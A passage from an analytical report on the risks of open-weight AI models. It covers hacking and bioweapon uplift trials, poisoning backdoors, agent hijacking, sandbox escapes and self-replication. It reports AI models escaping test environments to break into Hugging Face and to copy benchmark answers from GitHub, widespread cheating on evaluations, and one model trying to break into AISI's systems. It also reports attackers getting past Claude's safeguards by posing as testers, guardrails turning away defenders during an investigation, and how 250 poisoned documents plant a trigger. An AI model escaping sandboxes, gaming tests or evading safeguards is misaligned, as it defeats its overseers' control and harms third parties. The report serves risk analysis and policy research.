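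Closed models have since moved further ahead. In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a tougher range with modern defences and no route in built on purpose. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best models of the summer, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had again switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

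Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models with comparable hacking ability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. His forecast depends on the lag staying the same, but GLM-5.3's progress makes the forecast hard to dismiss.

### What attackers have used

None of these tests shows that anyone has attacked a real victim with an open model. In June 2026, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to ignore its refusals, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports. That is good evidence that criminals are interested, but it doesn't show that they have carried out an attack. Evidence that attackers used AI also reveals little about open weights unless somebody identifies the model. Expert Insights' *Frontier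 AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* mentions that Google disrupted the first campaign built on an AI-developed "zero-day" exploit (one for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about), but a campaign like that could have used either an open or a closed model.

Two well-documented incidents involved closed models. In 2025, Anthropic blamed a group backed by the Chinese state for an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Telepolis' *Chiny przeszły do ofensywy. Używają w tym celu sztucznej inteligencji* explains how the group used Claude. A human operator picked each target. Claude then surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, prepared the break-in and searched for valuable data, doing 80–90% of the work without help. The attackers got around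 Claude's safeguards by claiming to be running authorized security tests and by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked harmless.

A capable state-backed group therefore got what it wanted from a closed model. It may have preferred Claude because open models were then six to ten months behind. If so, the shorter lag since then would make an open model more attractive. Using Claude for espionage also has an obvious disadvantage, because Anthropic could study the operation and publish an account of it.

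In the second incident, the attackers were AI models rather than people. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had reduced the refusals that normally stop them from writing attack code. The models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, where they reached a database containing the answers to the test. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that the intruders were GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

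This case shows that keeping the weights private doesn't prevent an attack when the developer loses control of a model. It provides little evidence about how criminals would use open weights, since no outsider was misusing the model.

These two cases don't show that attackers mostly use closed models, because attacks with open models are less likely to enter the public record. Anthropic and OpenAI could search their own records, but Z.AI has none for a copy of GLM-5.3 on a private machine. The victim sees only the intrusion, which may look like the work of a person or of any other model. Neither this gap in the record nor forum talk shows that attacks with open models are common.

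### When closed models turn defenders away

The Hugging Face incident also tested the 2024 assumption about access. While investigating the break-in, Hugging Face tried to use leading American models and ran into their guardrails. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the company analysed the attack with GLM-5.2 instead. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the company ran the model on its own systems, and cites the episode to argue against banning Chinese open models.

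The guardrails presumably reacted to the attack code and logs that an investigator has to examine. Because attackers and defenders are hard to tell apart, safeguards can let attackers through or block defenders. Spies got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to be testers, while other safeguards stopped a victim during an emergency.

Two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, partly address this problem by letting vetted organizations use versions of their models with fewer restrictions on security work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the intrusion. Had Hugging Face joined earlier, it might not have needed an open model. But it is one of the best-known companies in AI, and if it wasn't enrolled, a regional hospital or a small software firm probably isn't either. Such organizations can't easily predict when they will need access, and an approval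 that takes days is little help during a break-in.

Defenders also use open models by choice. The security company Tenzai won a three-month hacking contest with Z.AI's models, according to Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*. Contestants looked for flaws in the networks of government agencies, banks, airlines and other organizations, and some used Claude or GPT. Z.AI has also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.AI has reason to make the list long because it is promoting its model, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Still, the contest is evidence that open models have defensive value on real networks. None of the simulated attacks can provide such evidence for offensive use.

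Organizations in the vetted programmes still have better AI than attackers who rely on open models. Epoch AI found in the summer of 2026 that these programmes controlled access to the strongest hacking abilities and that open models had not reached that level. For other defenders, the best unrestricted tool may be an open model that attackers can also download. These defenders no longer have better AI than attackers, but they still have some advantages because they can see their own code and logs.

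The assumption that defenders would invest in using the tools looks even weaker. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into the networks of some British companies on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. The NCSC now advises organizations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems they can't scan, patch or monitor. Many organizations will find that difficult, whatever models they have access to.

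### What open weights add now

The added risk depends heavily on the attacker. A small criminal group might have some technical skill but no exploit developers and no chance of getting into a vetted programme. Before August 2026, the best open models it could download had produced no full exploits on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 produced them in about one attempt in eight. Mythos Preview, the closest closed equivalent in Anthropic's test, was not on general sale, and the American models on general sale had filters. Publishing GLM-5.3 therefore probably gave such a group a capability it could not easily have obtained otherwise.

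That makes GLM-5.3 a reasonable candidate for a novel risk, but a novel risk must also involve a material amount of harm. ExploitBench supplies flaws that are already known, so a finished exploit mainly threatens people who haven't installed the fix. The group would still have to get a victim to open a malicious page, avoid detection and turn access into money. The group might also get past a closed model's filters, as the spies did, in which case the open weights would add less risk.

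Other attackers would gain less. An intelligence service that already employs exploit developers might save time and money with GLM-5.3 and would avoid leaving records with an American company, but it could have carried out many of the same attacks without it. A scammer who only needs a convincing email could already use a much older open model.

The 2024 judgement that the added risk was low therefore no longer reflects what open models can do. Whether it is also wrong about harm is unknown, because nobody has measured how many attacks would not have happened without open weights. To measure this, investigators would have to identify the model used in an attack, perhaps from a seized computer or a hosting company's records. They would then have to judge whether the same attacker would have succeeded with an older open model, ordinary hacking tools or a closed model with its safeguards on.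 Counting attacks before and after a release wouldn't be enough, because closed models improve over the same months.

A controlled experiment could give part of the answer sooner. Researchers could ask people of similar skill to attack the same simulated network, some using an open model and others using a closed model with the safeguards that ordinary customers get. The difference between the two groups' success rates would be the uplift from open weights. AISI's Zero Energy test did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and it ran them without the safeguards that this comparison would need.

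## Biological weapons

A biological attack could do far more damage than a fake photograph or a computer break-in, but there are almost no past attacks to learn from. The argument for restricting open weights as a precaution, before anyone has shown that they cause harm, therefore relies heavily on biological risk. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the American research institute RAND, cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Only 36 of them, or about 0.017%, used a biological weapon (the study mistakenly gives the share as 0.0001%). Those 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, or about nine in total.

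Fifty years without a mass-casualty attack of this kind is only limited evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of an attack were 5% every year, there would be an 8% chance of seeing none in 50 years. Smaller risks are even harder to detect. Suppose a new model doubled the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. That would add 100 expected deaths a year, but there would still be a 99% chance of no such attack in the next 50 years, so nobody could tell from the record of attacks that the risk had doubled.

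Opponents of restriction can also point to the rarity of attacks. Terrorists have to work in secret and with limited means, which makes a large biological attack very difficult, and better advice from a chatbot may not change that. But Mouton and colleagues attribute the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's well-known failure to use botulinum toxin on the Tokyo subway to a lack of knowledge about the bacterium that makes it. The dispute is largely about which of these obstacles matters more. Past attacks can't settle it, so researchers have given volunteers language models and measured how much the models help.

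### Early studies of planning

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon at MIT where 17 people spent one to three hours asking two versions of Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. One version had Meta's safeguards, and the other was a copy that outside developers had fine-tuned, for about $200, to stop refusing requests. The 1918 virus killed 50 to 100 million people, but it would probably not spread far today because most people have some immunity to its descendants.

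The participants had to say openly that they were planning an attack. The version of the model with safeguards almost always refused to help, and the altered version almost always tried to. No participant obtained all the necessary information, although one came very close.

The study had no group that used only the internet, so it can't show whether either version was better than a search engine. Gopal and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently skilled person could find enough information in published sources. But they compared a model with and without its safeguards, which addresses the question of openness more directly than anything in the later trials. Participants were told to make their malicious intent clear, which probably made the safeguards look too good, since a real attacker would lie. The researchers chose this to imitate a future model with reliable safeguards, and they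 note that the safeguarded version had the same knowledge and would reveal it to someone who worked hard enough to trick it.

A RAND study compared teams that wrote plans for a biological attack using only the internet with teams that also had a language model from the summer of 2023. It divided 12 teams of three people among four invented scenarios, with one internet-only team and two teams with a model in each. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Experts scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

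The people on a team seemed to matter more than the model. RAND added three teams with language models to one scenario. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. However, judging by its chat logs, it seems to have owed this score to careful reading of published research. It also skipped a formal review that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

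One of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The lack of a difference therefore partly reflects the model's safeguards, which someone with the weights could have removed. Walsh (2024) also thinks RAND may have overstated its result by announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because it had tested only planning. In the full study, the researchers are more careful and acknowledge that they did not measure how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

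OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 people. Half had a PhD in biology and laboratory experience, and the other half had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and experts marked the answers out of ten without knowing which group each came from.

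GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect anything except a very large effect. The experts may have gained more because they knew more biology, or because OpenAI gave only them a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

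People who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help with laboratory work in a trial of 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

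The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This was far below what anyone had expected:

| Completed the three core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by biology experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
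| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, the trial had little power to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet-only rate were exactly 6.6%, the rate with language models could plausibly be from 1.6% to 17%.

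To learn more from the data, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They did this after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis they had planned in advance. They estimate that language models make a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals have the same upper end by coincidence.)

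Suppose 30 out of 100 novices would succeed at a laboratory task using only the internet. The central estimate implies that about 43 would succeed with a language model. The interval runs from 22 to 79, so the trial can't rule out that the models lowered the success rate, had no effect, or doubled it. If the statistical model is sound, a fivefold increase is very unlikely. The statistical model also gives an 85.5% probability that language models help at least a little, so it would be wrong to report the trial as showing that they don't.

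Small benefits on individual tasks could add up to a large one over a whole project. If the benefits multiplied, a success rate 1.42 times as high on each of three tasks would make completing all three almost three times as likely. But the researchers' estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32 times, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The benefit was probably too uneven to multiply in this way. For example, language models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in a task that involved assembling DNA.

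Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session, though this was one positive result among several tests. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any language model, and the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells.

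The interval covers only the uncertainty within this trial, not how much models have improved since mid-2025 or how much they would help someone who already had laboratory training. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than a real project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two main funders. It advised on the design but had no authority over it.

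### Anthropic's findings in 2026

Newer models do much better on biology tests. Anthropic reports that within a year Claude went from scoring below leading experts to scoring well above them on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. By June 2026, its Mythos 5 model had scored 56%, compared with 22% for experts. The laboratory trial is a good reason to be cautious about such scores, since the models used in it had also done well on written tests.

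In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial of its model Mythos Preview with the safeguards removed. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders checked for 18 mistakes, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these mistakes and did significantly better than the six people with only the internet. Even the best protocol contained two of the mistakes, so none would have worked.

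The groups were too small to show a steady trend. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 fatal mistakes, compared with 5.6 for ten people using the older Opus 4.5, although the Opus 4.5 group could spread their work over an extra day.

Anthropic went further in June, when it released Mythos 5. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that can help people with a basic technical education make known weapons. Anthropic could not say confidently whether Mythos 5 had crossed this threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. The higher one covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of this threshold, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It said that, without safeguards, the model could probably speed up a well-funded expert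 team's work on a new biological weapon and "materially increase their chances of success".

The strongest evidence for crossing the higher threshold came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, used Mythos 5 to design a way of protecting a crop from an imaginary disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model can make up for missing expertise. But if all six teams were equally good, non-specialist teams would still take the top two places one time in five by chance, so the exercise was too small to show how much of the specialists' advantage had disappeared.

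In another trial, five three-person teams used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The teams said it gave them moderate to high help with most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic lists no comparison teams that used only the internet. It found that the model tended to choose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, invented data and citations, and sometimes carried out a plan after identifying a flaw in it. Nobody tested the model's biological designs in a laboratory.

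Anthropic has reasons to present its models as both powerful and safe enough to sell, and outsiders can't check most of this evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* suggests that the company's tests may understate the danger. In September, Anthropic again placed a new version, Mythos 5.1, below the higher threshold "with some uncertainty", but it had developed no new automated tests for that threshold since at least late May. The review also estimates that the human experts in an RNA sequence design test had two to ten times the model's resources.

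Anthropic judged in June that Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Mythos 5, would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop biological weapons. An open model that caught up with Sonnet 5 would therefore be much less worrying than one that caught up with Mythos 5.

### If open models catch up

Most of Anthropic's customers can use Mythos 5 only as Fable 5, the same model with filters that detect requests for advanced biology and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers fuller access. None of these controls would apply to an equally capable model that anyone could download.

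If the general lag of four to six months holds, an open model would match Mythos 5 between October and December 2026. The lag in biology may differ, and there seems to be no public measurement of it. As with hacking, it could be longer if Anthropic's filters keep advanced biology out of the answers that open developers copy, although developers can also train on scientific papers.

There is much less evidence about the open models themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that, of seven leading developers, only Anthropic had reported a trial of how much its models help people acquire biological weapons. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) had reported none. The count apparently left out OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, which was already a year and a half old. No such trial of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 seems to be public either, and the British and American government assessment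 of Kimi K3 covered only hacking.

The laboratory trial offers some indirect evidence about the open models of 2025. Its participants could use OpenAI's o3, and even the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss was on average no more capable than o3. If o3 and its rivals gave novices only modest help in the laboratory, gpt-oss probably didn't greatly improve their abilities either. The trial provides very little evidence about open models released a year later.

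The laboratory trial, the expert half of OpenAI's trial and Anthropic's trials all used closed models with some or all of their safeguards removed, so they estimate what an unrestricted model adds beyond internet access, whether or not its weights are public. Even a very large trial of this kind would not measure the effect of publishing the weights. As in the fraud example, that effect also depends on how many people the closed model's safeguards would have stopped and whether those people could use another good open model instead.

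How much an open release adds to the risk depends on the attacker. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined effort would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Keeping a model closed therefore gives only partial protection against such a state. A small group with some scientific training could hardly carry out such a theft, so it would gain more from an open release than a state would. A novice might gain less than such a group if laboratory work is still the main obstacle.

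### Models that read and write DNA

Besides chatbots, the open models that matter here include biological design models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations and to design new sequences, for example for medicines. The main concern is that they could help experts design something more dangerous than what exists in nature, since they can't teach a beginner how to work in a laboratory.

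The Arc Institute, a Californian research organization, and its partners released Evo 2 in 2025. It is one of the largest AI models trained on genetic code, with up to 40 billion parameters and about nine trillion letters of training data. Its developers published the weights, but they had trained the model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, other animals and plants. As they intended, the model performed poorly on those viruses.

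*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) tested whether that gap would last by fine-tuning Evo 2 on viruses from the excluded group. The model's predictions improved, even for viruses it had not been trained on. The recovered ability was weak, however. On one prediction task relevant to misuse, the model scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Excluding these viruses therefore makes misuse harder but does not reliably prevent it, and it also makes the model less useful to scientists who study them for legitimate purposes.

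General models are also getting better at this kind of work. Anthropic tested how well several models could predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble properly. Every Claude model it tested from Sonnet 4.6 onwards did better than a simple use of ESM-2, an open protein model from Meta. A rule that covered only specialized biology models would therefore miss some general models that can do similar work.

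The added risk from publishing Evo 2 is even less certain than that from publishing chatbots, because the human trials tested language models. An experiment like the one suggested for hacking could reduce this uncertainty. Trained biologists would work on a harmless design problem using either the downloaded model or a hosted version that refuses certain requests. Researchers would then have to make and test the designs in a laboratory, because a sequence that scores well on a computer may do nothing in a living cell.

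## Flaws and hidden behaviour that cannot be recalled

A model can cause harm even when its user doesn't intend any. It may write insecure code, follow instructions a stranger has hidden in a web page, or take an action nobody asked for. The developer of a closed model can correct such a fault for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. Moonshot could publish a corrected Kimi K3, but it couldn't make anyone install it.

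People keep using old weights, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A correction would also have to reach models that others have built on the original. Casper and colleagues point out that these models often pass through several developers in different countries, and that nobody can reliably track where they end up.

However, central control can spread faults as well as fixes. OpenAI's faulty update reached GPT-4o's users because the company changed the model they were all using. Someone who runs an open model can ignore a bad update, and can fine-tune their own copy to repair a fault without waiting for the developer.

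### How few documents can plant a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests can easily miss it because the testers don't know the trigger. An attacker might plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, putting documents online in the hope that a developer will collect them.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the share hardly matters. The researchers, from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each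 poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the tokens would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

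Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which may be harder to tamper with than the public web.

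The study did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. Earlier findings on this are inconclusive. When the researchers planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The models were also small; Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest one. The study shows that backdoors are easy to plant in the laboratory, but not that anyone could plant one in a leading commercial model.

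Closed models share this weakness. Their developers also train on web data, and the fine-tuning attack worked in the same way on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that the researchers altered through OpenAI's API. But open weights also let anyone add a backdoor to a popular model and upload the result as a supposedly harmless variant. Backdoors last longer in open models too. Once someone discovers the trigger, a closed developer can block it for every customer, but it keeps working on old copies of an open model for anyone who has read about it.

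### What outsiders can learn from the weights

Defenders of open models argue that outsiders can find such problems themselves instead of trusting the developer. The American security company CrowdStrike did something like this with DeepSeek-R1 in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied a detail irrelevant to the work, such as who the code was for or where those people were based. They used 121 versions of the instructions and ran each task five times with each version, collecting 30,250 responses. Another language model then scored the code for security flaws.

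Vulnerable code appeared in 19% of the responses when the instructions included no such detail, and in 27.2% when they mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

The Tibet figure is less solid than it looks. Each version of the instructions produced 250 responses, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. With 120 versions compared with the baseline, about six would differ significantly by chance at the usual 5% level. The example also changes both the industrial setting and the place. Still, chance probably doesn't explain why several topics sensitive to the Chinese government have the same effect. The scoring model is a smaller concern, since it was 91% accurate on 85 responses that a person had also scored, and its mistakes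 would create a false gap only if they were more common for the sensitive topics.

CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which affected its code. Researchers call this kind of spillover from narrow training "emergent misalignment". If CrowdStrike is right, the flaw is an accident, and any developer could introduce a similar one without knowing it.

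Having the weights let CrowdStrike run R1 without DeepSeek's app or API, so it could rule out an outside filter as the cause. It also let CrowdStrike read the model's reasoning. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, and its reasoning showed that it sometimes worked out a detailed plan for the task before refusing. By contrast, AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of part of a recent study because it lacked full access to their reasoning. But CrowdStrike's experiment consisted of sending prompts and scoring the answers, and an outsider could have done most of that through a closed model's API.

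Inspection is much harder when nobody knows what to look for. CrowdStrike could guess which topics to try, and says that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate, but an attacker's trigger could be any phrase. Three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 125 trillion triggers, far too many to test. Researchers with the weights can search more efficiently, because they can calculate how each part of the input affects the output, but Souly and colleagues leave detecting backdoors in finished models to future work. An open-weight developer may also withhold the training data, in which case inspectors cannot search it for 250 poisoned documents.

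Inspection can also come too late. CrowdStrike published its findings ten months after DeepSeek released R1. It advised companies to test a coding assistant thoroughly in the setting where they plan to use it. This testing helps a company choose a model but doesn't repair the copies already in use.

### Agents that follow a stranger's instructions

Many people now use models as agents, which read emails, websites and code and act on the user's behalf. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in this material, for example telling the agent to send the user's passwords to the attacker. The user is the victim and may never see the instructions.

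CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

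This ratio is consistent with very different levels of danger. If the American agents had followed 1% of the malicious instructions, R1-0528 would have followed 12%, and if they had followed 5%, it would have followed 60%. The evaluation also had a political purpose. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". That doesn't invalidate the measurement, but it is a reason to be careful about attributing the difference to openness. The models also differed in many other ways, including how much effort their developers had put into resisting such attacks.

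A later result suggests that openness is not the main cause. When CAISI tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which is also open, no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded. But a determined attacker wouldn't stop at published attacks, and CAISI has warned that systems that resist known attacks may have other weaknesses. It also recommends testing repeated attempts, since an attack that usually fails may eventually succeed.

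Open weights make an existing weakness easier to exploit. An attacker can test hidden instructions on a private copy, where no developer sees the failed attempts, until one works, and then use it against companies that run the same model. The developer of a closed model might notice the attempts and could train a new version to resist the attack. Companies that use open models have to protect themselves, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent sends a file or runs a new program. They can update this protection even if the weights never change, because it is part of ordinary software.

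### Kimi K3's trip to GitHub

In August 2026 Frontier Security, an American start-up, reported that Kimi K3 had reached the internet during a test of the model's defensive security skills. Frontier had built the test environment, or sandbox, with Inspect, free software from AISI. The company hadn't meant to allow internet access, but the settings let some traffic out, including connections to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes how the model probed its surroundings, found the connection, copied the test's official files and searched them for solutions.

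Frontier called Kimi K3's behaviour specification gaming, which means achieving the measured goal without doing what the tester intended. The model used no unknown software flaw to get out, and according to Insurance Journal (2026) it did not try to break into other companies' websites, as OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face the month before.

Frontier described the sandbox's open connection as a leak, but AISI replied that it had played no part in the test, that Inspect has no inherent vulnerability, and that users are responsible for their own settings. Those settings also affect how to interpret the model's behaviour. Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* quotes Frontier as saying that the sandbox blocked most other websites. An agent that could reach GitHub but almost nothing else might reasonably treat GitHub as permitted, though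 this is a weaker excuse for copying the answers.

Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, said that Kimi K3's lack of guardrails makes it "a very good hacking model". Looking up answers on a public website is poor evidence of that, and in government tests Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking.

Closed models also cheat. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model AISI checked tried to cheat on some of its hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, across 475 runs each. The true rates are probably higher, since AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often, so AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large influence on how often it cheats. Frontier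 described a single incident rather than a rate, so we can't tell whether Kimi K3 cheats more than these closed models.

One of AISI's own cases was more serious than Frontier's. A mistake had made a task impossible, and the model under test ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert, but AISI says it did no damage.

Frontier's better argument is that anyone can already download Kimi K3, whereas the American models in similar incidents were unreleased or had deliberately weakened safeguards (The Next Web, *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox*, 2026). Openness didn't cause the cheating, but it means that Moonshot can't retrain every copy to stop it, and it leaves monitoring to whoever runs the model. Asking the model about cheating isn't enough, because the models in AISI's study described their cheating as wrong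 less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their reasoning.

### When a model can copy itself

A more extreme concern is that an agent could set up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help, and that each copy could do the same. To spread this way, an agent has to obtain its own weights, get access to a powerful enough computer, install and start the copy, and keep it running.

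Researchers have tested parts of this process. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that agents built on two open models created a separate running copy of themselves, in 50% of trials with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 90% with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The agents already had access to their weights, so the trials show that they could copy files and start a program, but not that they could get past a company's security.

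AISI researchers broke self-replication into 20 groups of tasks in *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025). The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the groups. The models could rent cloud computers and steal weights that had only simple protection. They struggled with identity checks and keeping copies running reliably, and the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. All these models are far weaker than those of 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

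Publishing the weights removes the first obstacle, because an agent can then download its own weights like anyone else. How much this matters depends on how hard the weights would otherwise be to get. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing each of the other three steps, so it succeeds 12.5% of the time once the weights are public. If it had a 50% chance of stealing them from a closed developer, it would succeed 6.25% of the time, so publication doubles its chance of success. If the developer's security cut the chance of theft to 1%, it would succeed 0.125% of the time, and publication makes success 100 times as likely.

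Besides making a fault permanent, open release could make a loss of human control more likely than closed release does. Tse and colleagues saw no substantial evidence of this, but the missing step is a specific reason to think it possible. However, being able to copy itself doesn't give an agent a reason to do so, and a model as large as Kimi K3 can't hide on a laptop. A small model could spread to many more machines, but would probably be worse at finding them and avoiding detection.

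Publishing a model's weights also makes copying harder to notice. A closed developer can watch for a terabyte of data leaving its servers, but an AI agent downloading Kimi K3 would look like any other user. A cloud company would have a better chance of catching the agent when it tried to rent a computer large enough to run the copy, if the company checked who was paying.

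## What restrictions can reach and what they cost

A government can restrict an open model at several points, from the developer's decision to publish the weights to someone running them on a computer. The rules at each point apply to different people, and people can get around each of them.

| Point of control | Who must comply | What it can stop | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to publish | The developer | All copies of that model | Theft, or another developer's equal model |
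| Staged or vetted access | The developer and the approved users | Early use by everyone else | An approved user passes on the file |
| Hosting sites | Sites such as Hugging Face | Easy downloads | Foreign sites and direct file sharing |
| Cloud services | Companies that run models or rent out machines | Use by people without their own hardware | Foreign services, or small models run at home |
| Export licences | Exporters in one country | Transfers abroad | Smuggling, or a release from another country |
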